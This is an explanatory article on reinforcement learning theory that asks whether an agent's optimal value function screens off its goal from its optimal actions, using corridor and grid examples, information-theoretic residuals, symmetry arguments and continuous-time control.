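# Whether an agent's value function screens off its goals from its optimal actions

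## What are goals, values and optimal actions, and what does it mean for one to screen off another?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward over time. Most of its algorithms estimate a *value function*, which assigns to each situation the amount of reward the agent can expect from there on. An agent with a value function might be able to ignore its goal and simply head for situations with higher value. This works only if the value function contains everything about the goal that the best action depends on. In the vocabulary of probability theory, the value function must *screen off* the goal from the action. Whether it does depends on how "value" is defined.

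### States, actions and rewards

*Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), the field's standard textbook, models the problem as a *Markov decision process*. At each time step, the agent is in a *state* s, such as a board position or the joint angles of a robot arm, and picks an *action* a. It then receives a number called the *reward* and moves to the next state s′. The *transition probabilities* p(s′|s,a) give the chance of landing in each possible s′. For example, the textbook describes a robot that collects empty cans and has a battery that is either high or low. If the robot searches for cans on a high battery, the battery stays high with probability α and drops to low with probability 1 − α.

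These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, which is what "Markov" means. This restricts what counts as a state rather than what the world can be like. If last week's events affect what happens next, the state must include a record of them.

The agent should maximise the total reward over the future, not just the next reward. To keep that total finite, researchers usually multiply each reward by a *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay, so that the total is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on. Only the immediate reward counts when γ = 0, and there is no discounting when γ = 1, which is fine as long as every run ends.

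A *policy* gives the probability of taking each action in each state. An *optimal policy* is one that no other policy does better than from any state, and an *optimal action* is one that some optimal policy takes.

### Two senses of "goal"

A goal can be a *reward function*, a rule that fixes the reward for every situation. Sutton and Barto build on the reward hypothesis, which they credit to the computer scientist Michael Littman. It holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. On this reading, the can-collecting robot's goal is +1 per can, and a chess program's goal is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else.

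A goal can also be a *target state* that the agent tries to reach. Goal-conditioned reinforcement learning uses the word this way, and trains one agent to reach many different targets on request. *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (Hyeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) lets any state serve as a target g, and defines the reward r(s,g) as 0 at g and −1 in every other state. The agent receives −1 per step until it arrives, so the best policy reaches g fastest.

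Every target state therefore yields a reward function, but some reward functions don't correspond to any target state. The can-collecting robot, for example, has no state at which it has finished. A corridor with 100 cells has 100 possible targets but infinitely many possible reward functions, so a result about targets may not hold for rewards in general.

Giving a reward of −1 for each step is only one way to turn a target into a reward, and the choice affects whether values differ between actions. In an exercise by Sutton and Barto, a maze robot earns +1 for escaping and 0 at all other times, with no discounting. It stops getting better at escaping because a robot that wanders for an hour before leaving earns the same +1 as one that walks straight out. Every state from which escape is certain under optimal play has value 1, so no action looks better than another. If each step instead gives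 −1, slower escapes earn less total reward, and the values start to differ.

### Values and the Bellman equation

The value of a state under a given policy is the total reward an agent can expect if it starts in that state and follows that policy. Sutton and Barto illustrate this with a hole of golf in which each stroke earns a reward of −1. A player who uses only a putter needs six strokes from the tee, so the tee has value −6 for that player. The best play is two drives and a putt, so the tee has value −3 under that policy.

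The *optimal state value* V\*(s,g) is the best-play version: the highest expected total reward obtainable from state s under goal g. (Sutton and Barto leave out the g, because their problems have one goal at a time.) The *optimal action value* Q\*(s,a,g) is the expected total after taking action a first, however good or bad an idea that is, and playing optimally afterwards. The *Bellman equation*, after the mathematician Richard Bellman, connects the two:

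Q\*(s,a,g) = r(s,a,g) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a) V\*(s′,g), summing over s′

V\*(s,g) = max Q\*(s,a,g), taking the maximum over a

Here r(s,a,g) is the expected immediate reward. An action's value is this reward plus the expected discounted value of the next state, and a state's value is the value of the best action available in it. Substituting the first equation into the second leaves V\* on both sides, which gives a system with one equation per state. In a finite problem with discounting, this system has exactly one solution.

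Solving the system outright is seldom practical. Backgammon alone has about 10²⁰ states, by Sutton and Barto's count. Agents therefore have to estimate values, and many use two trained parts, a *critic* that estimates values and an *actor* that chooses actions. In *offline training*, the setting Hyeon and colleagues study, the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded behaviour without trying anything out in the environment. Estimation introduces errors, but the question about screening off arises even when every value is exactly right.

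### A corridor of integers

The simplest place to see it is a corridor whose cells are the integers, with two moves, +1 and −1, that always work. Hyeon and colleagues use this line for a thought experiment, with a discount factor. Write d for the distance |s − g|. The optimal value is then −(1 − γᵈ)/(1 − γ), which for γ = 0.9 and a target three cells away comes to −(1 + 0.9 + 0.81) = −2.71. As γ approaches 1 the formula settles down to something much plainer:

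V\*(s,g) = −|s − g|

The value is minus the distance. From here on the corridor has no discounting, and a run ends on arrival, so V\*(g,g) = 0.

Put the agent at 0 and the target at 3. The trip takes three steps, so V\*(0,3) = −3. Moving right costs 1 and leaves the agent at cell 1, two steps short of the target, so Q\*(0,+1,3) = −1 − 2 = −3. Moving left also costs 1 but leaves the agent at cell −1, four steps short, so Q\*(0,−1,3) = −1 − 4 = −5. The difference of 2 is the price of a wrong move: one step wasted and one more to undo it. Doing the same sum for the neighbouring cells gives this:

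| Cell s | V\*(s,3) | Q\* for moving right | Q\* for moving left |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −4 | −4 | −6 |
| 0 | −3 | −3 | −5 |
| 1 | −2 | −2 | −4 |
| 2 | −1 | −1 | −3 |
| 3 | 0 | (arrived) | (arrived) |
| 4 | −1 | −3 | −1 |

People use "value" for three different things in this table, and much of the confusion about whether values can replace goals comes from switching between them.

One is the single number at the agent's current cell, here −3. The agent can't choose a move from that number alone, because a target at cell −3 would give the same number but the agent would have to move in the opposite direction.

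Another is the function over all states for a fixed goal, which is the whole V\* column (continued in both directions). An agent that has this column and knows where each move leads can compare −2 at cell 1 with −4 at cell −1 and go right. Sutton and Barto call this a one-step search. Both moves give the same immediate reward here, so the reward doesn't affect the comparison.

The last function, shown in the two Q\* columns, gives a value for each action in each state. With it, the agent only has to compare −3 with −5 and doesn't need to know how the corridor works. Sutton and Barto describe action values as a cache of all the one-step searches, which requires storing a bigger table.

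A single value is therefore not enough to find the optimal actions without knowing the goal. The value function over states is enough if we also have a map of the corridor, and the value function over states and actions is enough by itself.

### Screening off

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach introduced the term in *The Direction of Time*, which appeared in 1956, after his death. His definition, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) gives it, is that C screens off A from E when

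P(E | A and C) = P(E | C)

Once C is in hand, learning A makes no difference to the probability of E.

The standard example is a barometer. A storm is more likely when the mercury drops, but the barometer doesn't affect the weather. A fall in air pressure causes both. For someone who already knows that the pressure has fallen, the reading adds nothing to the forecast. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020) notes that if the pressure falls but the mercury sticks in a faulty barometer, a storm is exactly as likely as it would have been with a working one.

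The same article points out that if a quantity screens off A from E, a *coarsening* of it, meaning a less detailed version, may not. For example, if a forecaster knows only that the pressure is "low", the barometer is still informative because it shows how low. The number V\*(0,3) = −3 is a coarsening of the full table of values, since it is only one entry. It may therefore fail to screen off the goal from the best action even where the whole table does.

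Screening off can also arise without a common cause. Reichenbach described a chain in which A causes C, C causes E, and A affects E only through C. An agent might look like such a chain, with its goal fixing its values and its values fixing its action. It is easy to build an agent whose goal affects its actions only through one number, by giving the actor only that number and the current state. This design makes the state and number together screen off the goal from the agent's actual actions. It doesn't follow that they screen off the goal from the actions the agent ought to take to reach its target. The screening-off question here is about those optimal actions, which stay the same however the agent is built.

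### Sufficient statistics

Statisticians had a closely related idea three decades before Reichenbach's book. *On the Mathematical Foundations of Theoretical Statistics* (Fisher, 1922) describes the purpose of statistics as reducing data, which means replacing many figures with a few that ideally keep all the relevant information. A *statistic* is any quantity computed from a sample. It is *sufficient* for an unknown parameter when no other statistic from the same sample adds any information about that parameter. For example, if a bent coin is tossed 100 times, the number of heads is sufficient for the coin's bias, because the order of the heads and tails adds nothing. In Reichenbach's terms, the number of heads screens off the rest of the sample from the bias.

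A summary can be correct and still leave out relevant information. The astronomer Arthur Eddington had claimed that the best way to estimate the spread of a normal distribution was to average the absolute deviations from the mean. Fisher showed that the average of the *squared* deviations contains all the sample's information about the spread (Hand, 2015, *From evidence to understanding*). Both formulas give the right answer when applied to the whole population, but Eddington's discards some of the information in a sample. By Fisher's reckoning, it takes about 14 per cent more observations to make up for the loss.

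Fisher also noticed that what counts as relevant information depends on the question. A statistician who needs only the standard deviation can discard information that would be needed to estimate the mean. For an agent, the goal corresponds to the sample, the value to the statistic, and the optimal action to the unknown quantity. A summary of the goal may be sufficient for working out how far away the target is but not which way to go.

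### Measuring what is left over, in bits

Screening off, as defined so far, either holds or fails. To say *how badly* it fails takes a measure of information. One bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. More generally the uncertainty, or *entropy*, of a quantity A is H(A) = −Σ p log₂ p, summed over its possible outcomes. A coin that lands heads three times in four has an entropy of 0.81 bits, and a two-headed coin has none. The *mutual information* I(A;G) is the amount by which learning G reduces the uncertainty about A. The *conditional mutual information* is the reduction that G still brings to someone who already knows Z:

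I(A;G|Z) = H(A|Z) − H(A|G,Z)

Suppose A is the result of a fair coin toss, and G is a notebook that correctly records it. Reading the notebook removes all uncertainty about the result, so I(A;G) = 1 bit. Now let Z be a photograph of the coin. If the photograph is sharp, the notebook provides no further information about the toss, so I(A;G|Z) = 0 and the photograph screens off the notebook from the toss. If the photograph is so blurred that heads and tails look alike, the notebook still provides the full 1 bit. If the camera takes sharp photographs half the time and blurred ones the other half, I(A;G|Z) averages 0.5 bits.

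Extra knowledge can also increase the measure. Lecture slides by Xie give the standard example of two independent coin tosses, where neither toss carries any information about the other. Suppose someone learns the total number of heads. Half the time the total is 0 or 2, which determines both tosses and leaves nothing to learn. The other half of the time it is 1, and seeing one coin then determines the other, which is worth 1 bit. On average, the dependence rises from zero to half a bit. Giving an agent one more quantity therefore doesn't always reduce how much the goal could add, so the effect has to be calculated.

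For agents, Hyeon and colleagues use the conditional mutual information I(A;G|S,Z), where A is the optimal action, G is the goal, S is the current state and Z is whatever the agent retains of the goal. This quantity is zero exactly when S and Z together screen off the goal from the optimal action.

That number is an average over goals, weighted by how often each one comes up, so a Z that fails completely on one rare goal can still score very close to zero. It can also depend on how ties are broken. When two actions are equally good, there is no single optimal action, so Hyeon and colleagues fix one optimal policy in advance. If that policy breaks ties differently for different goals, the measure can rise above zero even though either action would do equally well. The corridor avoids this problem because in every cell but the target, one move shortens the trip and the other lengthens it.

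## When is a value function enough to choose the best action?

In the corridor, an agent can choose its best next move from action values alone, or from state values and a map. In other environments, action values are enough with little more than a sensible rule for breaking ties, while state values require both the map and a restriction on the rewards. This restriction is easy to overlook because the corridor meets it.

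### Action values

An action a is optimal in state s under goal g exactly when no other action has a higher value of Q\*(s,a,g). Once the agent has these values for every action, it can find an optimal action by picking the highest, without needing the goal or the transition probabilities. If Q\*(s,a,g) = Q\*(s,a,g′) for every action a, then goals g and g′ have the same optimal actions at s, so the values at s screen off the goal from the optimal action.

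The proof is short because the list is already almost the answer. Whoever computed the list had to know the goal, but the agent only reads the best action from it.

The agent also needs very little of the full table. At cell 0 of the corridor, with the target at 3, it needs only two values, −3 and −5. Any other pair with the same ranking, such as 10 and 1, leads to the same move. The size of the gap between them matters only when the agent's values contain errors.

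### State values and a map

Now suppose the agent has V\*(s,g) for every state, along with the transition probabilities p(s′|s,a). By the Bellman equation, an action's value is its immediate reward plus γ Σ p(s′|s,a) V\*(s′,g). Assume that all actions available in a given state earn the same immediate reward. Then neither the reward nor the positive factor γ affects how the actions rank. The ranking depends only on the sum, which is the average value of the states that the action may lead to. The sum depends on the goal only through V\*, so two goals with the same V\* have the same optimal actions in every state.

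The map adds no information about the goal, because the moves work the same way whatever the target is. But the agent still needs the map to choose the best action. If someone swaps the buttons that move the agent left and right, the V\* column stays the same but the best button changes. An agent that knew the target but not what the buttons do couldn't choose the best one either.

Few robots come with a map, but recorded behaviour can be used instead. *HIQL* (Park, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023) describes an offline method that does this, with the same corridor as a toy example. The method first trains a value function on recordings that may contain only states, such as video. It then trains the actor on recordings that also contain actions, favouring actions that led to high-value states.

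The method assumes that outcomes are certain. When they are random, you can't tell from a recording of a good outcome whether the action or luck produced it. The learned values then tend to be too high, as if the agent could control the luck.

### Why the rewards have to be equal

If actions in the same state can earn different immediate rewards, V\* and a map may not be enough to choose the best action. For example, consider a single state where the agent can go left or right, and either action ends the run. Goal 1 gives a reward of 1 for left and 0 for right, and goal 2 gives 0 for left and 1 for right. V\* is 1 in this state under both goals and the map is the same, but the best action is different.

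| | Goal 1 | Goal 2 |
|---|---|---|
| V\* at the start | 1 | 1 |
| V\* once the run is over | 0 | 0 |
| Q\* for left | 1 | 0 |
| Q\* for right | 0 | 1 |

V\* is identical everywhere under both goals, but the best actions are opposite, so an agent with only V\* and a perfect map has to guess. If both goals are equally likely, it earns 0.5 on average instead of 1. Learning the goal would give it one bit of information about the best action, which is enough to settle the choice between the two.

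A designer can fix this by rewarding states instead of actions. Suppose that left leads to one room and right to another, and that the agent receives its reward one step later, for being in the room. Under goal 1, the left room now has value 1 and the right room has value 0. Under goal 2, these values are swapped. V\* now differs between the goals, and a one-step search finds the best action. The same fix works in general if the designer adds the agent's previous state and action to the state description, but this creates many more states.

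The problem doesn't arise for goals that are target states when the agent receives −1 for every step, since all moves then have the same reward. Another common choice, a reward of +1 on arrival and 0 before that, breaks this condition. Take the corridor with γ = 0.9, a target at cell 3 and a run that ends on arrival. Cell 2 has value 1 and cell 1 has value 0.9, but cell 3 has value 0 because no reward is left after arrival. An agent at cell 2 that compared only its neighbours' values would turn back to cell 1. The target can still be identified from the V\* column, since each target produces a different column, but the agent can no longer find its move by heading for the higher value.

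Unequal rewards do no harm if the unequal part has nothing to do with the goal and the agent knows it. For example, a robot may use more energy climbing than rolling, wherever it is going. The reward then splits into a part k(s,g), which is the same for all actions, and a known part c(s,a), which is the same for all goals. The first drops out of the comparison, and the agent ranks its actions by

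c(s,a) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a) V\*(s′,g)

The agent now also has to know the discount factor, γ. In an exercise by Sutton and Barto, going left gives a reward of 1 immediately and 0 on the way back, while going right gives 0 immediately and 2 on the way back. The state on the right always has the higher value, but its reward arrives a step later, so a round trip to the right is worth 2γ and one to the left is worth 1. Going left is therefore better whenever γ is below 0.5.

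### Which changes to the values are harmless?

An agent might store a distorted version of V\*, such as its square or its logarithm. Whether this changes its actions depends on whether outcomes are random. (Assume again that all actions in a state earn the same immediate reward.)

When outcomes are certain, each action leads to a single next state, and the agent picks the action whose next state has the highest value. A strictly increasing transformation keeps all values in the same order, so the agent picks the same action. In the earlier corridor example, the discounted value, −(1 − γᵈ)/(1 − γ), is an increasing function of the undiscounted value, −d, so the agent makes the same moves with or without discounting.

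When outcomes are random, the agent has to compare actions by the average value of the states they lead to, and that average depends on the sizes of the values as well as their order. For example, one action might lead to a state worth 5 for sure, while another leads with equal probability to a state worth 0 or 9. The gamble is worth 4.5 on average, so the sure 5 is better. Squaring all the values keeps their order, but the sure option is then worth 25 and the gamble averages 40.5, so an agent using the squared values would choose the worse action.

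Multiplying all values by a positive number or adding the same constant to all of them preserves every comparison between gambles, because the averages change in the same way. No other transformation does this. For example, a sure 5 ties with an even chance of 0 or 10. To preserve every tie of this kind, a transformation must send the midpoint of any two values to the midpoint of their transformed values, and the only increasing functions that do so are straight lines.

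This matters in practice because very large values make training unstable. Pohlen, Piot and colleagues (2018), in *Observe and Look Further*, trained an agent on Atari video games using action values compressed by the function

h(z) = sign(z)(√(|z| + 1) − 1) + 0.01z

"Observe and Look Further" proves that compressing an agent's action values leaves the optimal policy unchanged if the environment is deterministic. For random environments, its guarantee that the compressed values keep actions in the right order covers only multiplying the values by a positive constant. The paper's agent beat the average human player on 40 of 42 Atari games.

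Compressing a finished list of action values would always be harmless, because it preserves their ranking. Compressing inside the Bellman equation, before taking the average, can change which action ranks first. Under this formula, a sure 5 becomes about 1.50. An even chance of 0 or 11 is worth 5.5, but the average of its compressed values is only about 1.29. The agent would therefore choose the sure 5 and be too cautious, whereas the squared values made it too fond of gambles.

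Changing the rewards also has a different effect from changing the values. Adding 2 to every entry of V\* in the corridor doesn't change the agent's moves, but adding 2 to every reward raises the reward per step from −1 to +1, so the agent does best by never arriving.

### Continuous time

Cars and robot arms move continuously rather than in steps. Their state x changes at a rate f(x,a) that depends on the state and the action. Doya (2000), in *Reinforcement Learning In Continuous Time and Space*, starts from the continuous version of the Bellman equation, which researchers call the *Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation*:

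V\*(x)/τ = max [ r(x,a) + ∇V\*(x) · f(x,a) ], taking the maximum over a

Here r is the reward rate, and τ sets how quickly the agent discounts the future. The gradient ∇V\* gives the slope of the value in each direction, and its product with f is the rate at which the value rises as the agent moves. The goal doesn't appear in the equation because it is fixed. The optimal action is the one that achieves the maximum.

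The equation follows from looking ahead by a very short time δ. The agent collects a reward of about r(x,a)δ and ends up in a state worth about V\*(x) + ∇V\*(x) · f(x,a)δ. V\*(x) is the same for every action, so the value function affects which action is best only through its slope.

Tedrake (2024), in *Underactuated Robotics*, works through the case of a brick that slides without friction. The agent pushes it with a force u and should bring it to rest at position 0. If q is the position and v the velocity, the agent pays a running cost of q² + v² + u². The lowest total cost from any starting point is then

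J(q,v) = √3q² + 2qv + √3v²

and the best force is u = −q − √3v. This is minus half the slope of J in the direction of v. The slope in the direction of q doesn't matter, because a push changes the velocity at once and the position only later.

If the brick is still at rest at 0 but the target is at either +1 or −1, the lowest total cost is √3 (about 1.73) in both cases, so the agent can't tell from the level which way to push. The slope in the direction of v is −2 for the target at +1 and +2 for the target at −1, so the best forces are +1 and −1, respectively.

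Adding 100 to J would leave these forces unchanged, but doubling J would double them, because the agent weighs the slope against a penalty for pushing that would stay the same. Doya shows that the scale of J stops mattering when force is limited and the penalty shrinks to zero. The best policy is then to always push with full force, and the agent needs only the sign of the slope to choose a direction.

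When the motion is partly random, the gradient may not be enough. *Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Stochastic Control Problems* (Munos and Bourgine, 1997) gives an optimal policy that also depends on the second derivatives of the value function (how sharply it curves). Random jitter raises the average value where the function curves upwards and lowers it where the function curves downwards, so the agent has to take curvature into account only if some actions cause more jitter than others. This is the continuous form of the problem with squared values, since squaring changes the curvature.

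The gradient also has to exist, and Tedrake points out that optimal value functions often have sharp creases where it doesn't. One example is the value function for bringing a brick to a stop at a target in the shortest time with limited force. At a crease, the agent has to compare values at nearby states instead.

Continuous time causes a different problem for action values. Suppose the agent in the corridor moves at speed 1, chooses a direction every δ seconds and receives a reward of −1 per second. With the target 3 units to the right, moving right is worth −3 and moving left is worth −3 − 2δ. The gap is 2 when δ = 1 but only 0.02 when δ = 0.01. Tallec, Blier and Ollivier proved in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization* (2019) that, under smoothness assumptions, the action values in any such problem approach the state value as the time step shrinks. In the limit,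 all actions have the same value, so action values can't rank them.

The remedy, taken from earlier work by Leemon Baird, is to store the difference between the action value and the state value, divided by δ. In the corridor, this quantity is 0 for moving right and −2 for moving left, however small δ becomes.

### Ties, worse policies, hidden states and inexpressible goals

The proofs above show that values determine the *set* of optimal actions. If several actions tie for the highest value, the values screen off the goal from the agent's choice only if its rule for breaking ties ignores the goal, as it would if the agent took the first tied action in a fixed list or tossed a coin. A rule that depends on the goal loses no reward, because any way of dividing probability among the tied actions is optimal, as Sutton and Barto note.

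The values must also be those of the optimal policy. Suppose an agent can go to room x, where it gets a reward of 5, or to room y, where it must press one of two buttons. Under goal 1 the buttons give rewards of 10 and −10, and under goal 2 both give 0. Under a policy that chooses at random, room x has value 5 and room y has value 0 for both goals. An agent that relies on these values goes to room x. This is optimal under goal 2, but under goal 1 the agent could have got 10 in room y.

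The values of a suboptimal policy can still help. If an agent picks, in every state, the action that looks best according to the values of its old policy, the *policy improvement theorem* guarantees that the new policy is at least as good as the old one. Following the new policy for one step and the old one afterwards does at least as well as following the old one throughout. The same is true from the next state, so following the new policy for two steps does at least as well as following it for one, and so on until the new policy has replaced the old one. If the new policy is no better anywhere, the values satisfy the Bellman equation for V\*, and both policies are optimal. In a finite problem, repeating the procedure reaches an optimal policy after finitely many rounds. In the example with two rooms, the agent first learns which button to press under goal 1. This raises the value of room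 y to 10, so the agent goes there in the next round.

The agent must also know which state it is in, because otherwise even perfect action values for every state may mislead it. Suppose one of two doors hides a prize of 10 and the other a fine of 10, and the agent doesn't know which is which. It can open a door, pay 1 to peek, or pay 0.5 to wait. An agent that knew where the prize was would open that door next, so the action value is 9 for peeking and 9.5 for waiting, wherever the prize is. Opening a given door is worth 10 in one case and −10 in the other. An agent that averages these values gets 0 for each door, so it waits. Waiting reveals nothing, so it faces the same choice again and waits forever.

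The values are misleading because they assume that the agent will know the state from the next step on. Defining values over *belief states*, which record the probability the agent gives to each possible state, fixes this. The next belief depends only on the current belief, the action and what the agent observes, so beliefs are Markov states and the earlier results apply to them. When the agent gives the two doors equal probability, peeking is worth 9 and waiting is worth 8.5.

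Finally, some goals have no value function because no reward function expresses them. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives examples for rewards that depend only on the current state, the action and the next state. In one, there are two states and two actions, and the agent must use each action in exactly one of the states.

For example, suppose a robot moves back and forth between two rooms and presses a red or a green button in each. Its goal is to press different buttons in the two rooms. A reward that depends only on the current room and the button pressed there can't express this goal. The total reward is a sum of what the robot earns in each room, so the totals for red–green and green–red add up to the same number as the totals for red–red and green–green. The two good policies therefore can't both beat the two bad ones. If the state also recorded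 the last button the robot pressed, a reward for switching buttons would express the goal.

Goals that match no reward function turned up in nearly every setting that Abel and colleagues tried. They drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions. The share of sets that matched a reward function fell as the acceptable policies became more different from each other. Abel and colleagues also gave an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward function or establishes that none exists.

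The table below summarises the cases, assuming that some reward function expresses the goal, that the agent knows its current state except where noted, and that it breaks ties without regard to the goal.

| What the agent has | What it can choose | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| V\* at the current state only | No reliable choice | Targets at 3 and −3 both give −3 |
| V\* at every state, no map | No reliable choice | Swapping the buttons leaves V\* unchanged |
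| V\* at every state and a map | The best action | All actions must earn the same immediate reward, or differ only by known amounts that don't depend on the goal |
| The same, but the goal sets a different reward for each action | No reliable choice | The example with two actions |
| An increasing transformation of V\* and a map | The best action if outcomes are certain | Equal immediate rewards; with random outcomes, only positive scaling and adding a constant are always safe |
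| The gradient of V\* at the current state, the law of motion and the action costs | The best action in continuous time | The gradient must exist; if actions differ in how much jitter they cause, the agent also needs the curvature |
| Q\* at the current state, or just its ranking | The best action, without a map | Fails in the limit of continuous time unless rescaled |
| The values of a worse policy, a map and the rewards | An action at least as good as that policy's | May not be the best action |
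| V\* or Q\* for every state, but not the current state | No reliable choice | The agent needs values over belief states |

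## Can two goals have the same value and call for different actions?

They can. In the corridor, targets at cells 1 and −1 both have value −1 for an agent at cell 0, but the optimal move is right for the first and left for the second.

Hyeon and colleagues make the point by comparing two *goal encodings*, which are compressed descriptions of the goal for the part of the agent that acts. One encoding is the displacement s − g, and the other is the distance |s − g|. For an agent at cell 0, they look like this:

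| Target g | Displacement s − g | Distance | V\*(0,g) | Best move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | right |
| −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | left |
| 3 | −3 | 3 | −3 | right |
| −3 | 3 | 3 | −3 | left |

The distance and the displacement to the target each determine the value exactly, but only the displacement determines the move, because its sign gives the direction. An actor that receives only the distance gets the same input for targets 1 and −1, so training cannot make it go right for one and left for the other.

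### Value level sets

The *value level set* for a state s and a number v is the set of all goals g with V\*(s,g) = v. In the corridor, each value below zero has a level set of two goals, one on either side of the agent. On an unbounded square grid where the agent can move up, down, left or right, the goals d steps away form a diamond of 4d cells, so 4 goals have a value of −1 and 40 have a value of −10. In a three-dimensional grid, 402 goals have a value of −10.

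A level set with many goals is a problem for the agent only if those goals require different actions. If forty goals in the same level set all require the agent to start by going up, it can choose its next move without knowing which goal it has.

### How much information is missing?

Hyeon and colleagues measure the trouble by the residual I(A;G|S,V), which is how much the goal still tells about the optimal action once the state and the value are known. Since V can be calculated from the state and the goal, the residual is

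I(A;G|S,V) = H(A|S,V) − H(A|S,G)

If the targets at 1 and −1 in the corridor are equally likely, an agent that knows the value but not the target considers left and right equally likely to be the best move, so H(A|S,V) = 1 bit. An agent that knows the target has no uncertainty, so H(A|S,G) = 0. The residual is therefore 1 bit. It drops to 0.81 bits if the target is on the right 75% of the time, and to 0.08 bits if it is there 99% of the time.

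Knowing the value can't make the residual larger than it would be without the value, although extra knowledge sometimes has that effect. Because V depends only on the state and the goal, the information splits neatly:

I(A;G|S) = I(A;V|S) + I(A;G|S,V)

The left side is all the information the goal gives about the action in a given state, and the value accounts for part of it. When the targets are at 1 and −1, the left side is 1 bit and the value accounts for none of it.

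On the grid, four goals are adjacent to the agent, and each needs a different move. If they are equally likely, the residual is 2 bits.

For goals further away, ties come in. Hyeon and colleagues divide the probability equally among tied actions in their own grid experiments. Under that rule, suppose that the goal is equally likely to be any of the 4d cells at distance d. All four moves are equally likely overall, so H(A|S,V) is still 2 bits. Four of the cells lie straight ahead in one of the four directions and have a single best move. The other 4(d − 1) cells lie off to one side and have two equally good moves, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty even for an agent that knows the goal. H(A|S,G) is therefore (d − 1)/d, and the residual is

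2 − (d − 1)/d = 1 + 1/d

This gives 1.5 bits at distance 2 and approaches 1 bit for distant goals, because two of the four moves bring the agent closer to most of them.

### A lower bound

Hyeon and colleagues also derive a lower bound on the residual that requires only a yes-or-no question about the action. Choose a set B of actions, which may be different for each state and value. In the corridor, B could contain only "right". Then

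I(A;G|S,V) ≥ 2 E[Var(P(A ∈ B | S,V,G) | S,V)]

Here P(A ∈ B | S,V,G) is the probability that the optimal action is in B for a particular goal. The variance measures how much this probability differs between goals of equal value, and E averages over states and values. The bound is in *nats*, the unit of information for natural logarithms. One bit is about 0.69 nats.

The proof begins by replacing the action with the answer to "is it in B?". The action determines the answer, so the answer can't carry more information about the goal than the action does. Let p be the probability of a yes given the goal, and p̄ its average over goals of equal value. The information in the answer is the average *Kullback–Leibler divergence* between a yes-or-no outcome with probability p and one with probability p̄. The divergence is zero when p = p̄ and grows as p gets further from p̄. By Pinsker's inequality,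 a standard result, it is at least 2(p − p̄)². The average of (p − p̄)² over the goals is the variance, which gives the bound.

In the corridor, p is 1 for the target on the right and 0 for the target on the left, so p̄ is ½. Each value of p differs from p̄ by ½, so the variance is ¼ and the bound is 0.5 nats. The true residual is 0.69 nats.

With four adjacent goals on the grid, the best choice of B contains two of the moves. The variance is still ¼ and the bound 0.5 nats, but the true residual is 1.39 nats. The bound can never exceed 0.5 because a quantity between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most ¼. The bound can therefore establish that a clash exists, but it gives little information about the clash's size.

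It also does not show how often clashes occur. The variance is positive only if some set of actions is more likely to be right for one goal than for another of equal value, which is roughly what a clash is.

### How common are clashes?

Hyeon and colleagues expect to find pairs of goals with the same value but different optimal actions in almost any environment beyond simple one-dimensional tasks, and they give two informal arguments. One is that symmetry produces such pairs. For example, an agent at a fork in the road may have one goal down each branch at the same distance.

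A theorem about robots makes this argument exact. Tangri, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Equivariant Goal Conditioned Contrastive Reinforcement Learning*, consider environments that work the same way after a transformation h, such as a rotation. If h is applied to the state, the action and the goal together, the action value doesn't change:

Q\*(hs,ha,hg) = Q\*(s,a,g)

Taking the maximum over actions gives V\*(hs,hg) = V\*(s,g), and the best action for the transformed problem is the original best action transformed by h. If h leaves the current state s unchanged, as a quarter turn around the agent's cell does on an empty grid, then g and hg have the same value from s, but the best action turns with the goal.

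Tangri and colleagues build this into their agents. The critic's output can't change when the state, action and goal rotate together, and the actor's output must rotate when the state and goal do. In their block-handling tasks, though, only the horizontal displacement in an action rotates with the scene. The vertical movement, the turn of the gripper and the command to open or close it stay the same. So if the best next action is to close the gripper, goals on opposite sides of the table call for the same action.

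Symmetry also gives different *states* the same value. *Sample Complexity of Equivariant Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the version of the theorem without a variable goal, in which mirrored states have equal values but call for mirrored actions. The agent can still choose the right action because it knows which state it is in.

Exact symmetry is easy to break. Suppose a step to the left in the corridor gives a reward of −√2 instead of −1. A target m cells to the right has value −m, and a target n cells to the left has value −n√2. These values are never equal, because √2 is irrational, so an agent that knows the exact value and can do enough arithmetic could work out which target it has. It would need a precise value, since a target 7 cells to the right has value −7 and one 5 cells to the left has value about −7.07.

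But this exception holds only because the targets are whole cells. If a target can be anywhere along the line, its value falls continuously from 0 as it moves away from the agent in either direction, so it must pass through −1 on both sides. This happens 1 unit to the right and about 0.71 units to the left, so targets at those two points have the same value but call for different actions.

The other argument is that level sets in high-dimensional spaces are large. If specifying a goal takes six numbers, fixing the value typically removes only one degree of freedom and leaves a five-dimensional surface of goals. Hyeon and colleagues argue that such a surface almost always includes goals that need different actions. That is plausible for a robot arm in open space, where the surface surrounds the arm, but it isn't proven in general. The whole surface could lie behind a single door, and then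 every goal on it could call for the same action, moving toward the door.

### When equal value does no harm

An agent in a room with one exit has to head for that exit to reach any goal outside, and an agent on a one-way path has only one possible move. In both cases, any number of goals can have the same value and still call for the same action.

*State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables* (Jong and Stone, 2005) gives the general condition, called *policy irrelevance*. An agent can ignore a variable in a given situation if some action is optimal whatever the variable's value. By this condition, an agent can act optimally without knowing which goal in a level set it has if at least one action is optimal for every goal in the set.

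The residual can be positive even when this condition holds. Suppose the goal is either two cells to the right, or one cell to the right and one up, with equal probability. Going right is optimal in both cases. But in the second case going up is equally good, so under the rule that splits ties evenly, the best action is "right" with probability ¾ overall. The residual is 0.81 − 0.5 = 0.31 bits, even though the agent loses nothing by going right first in either case.

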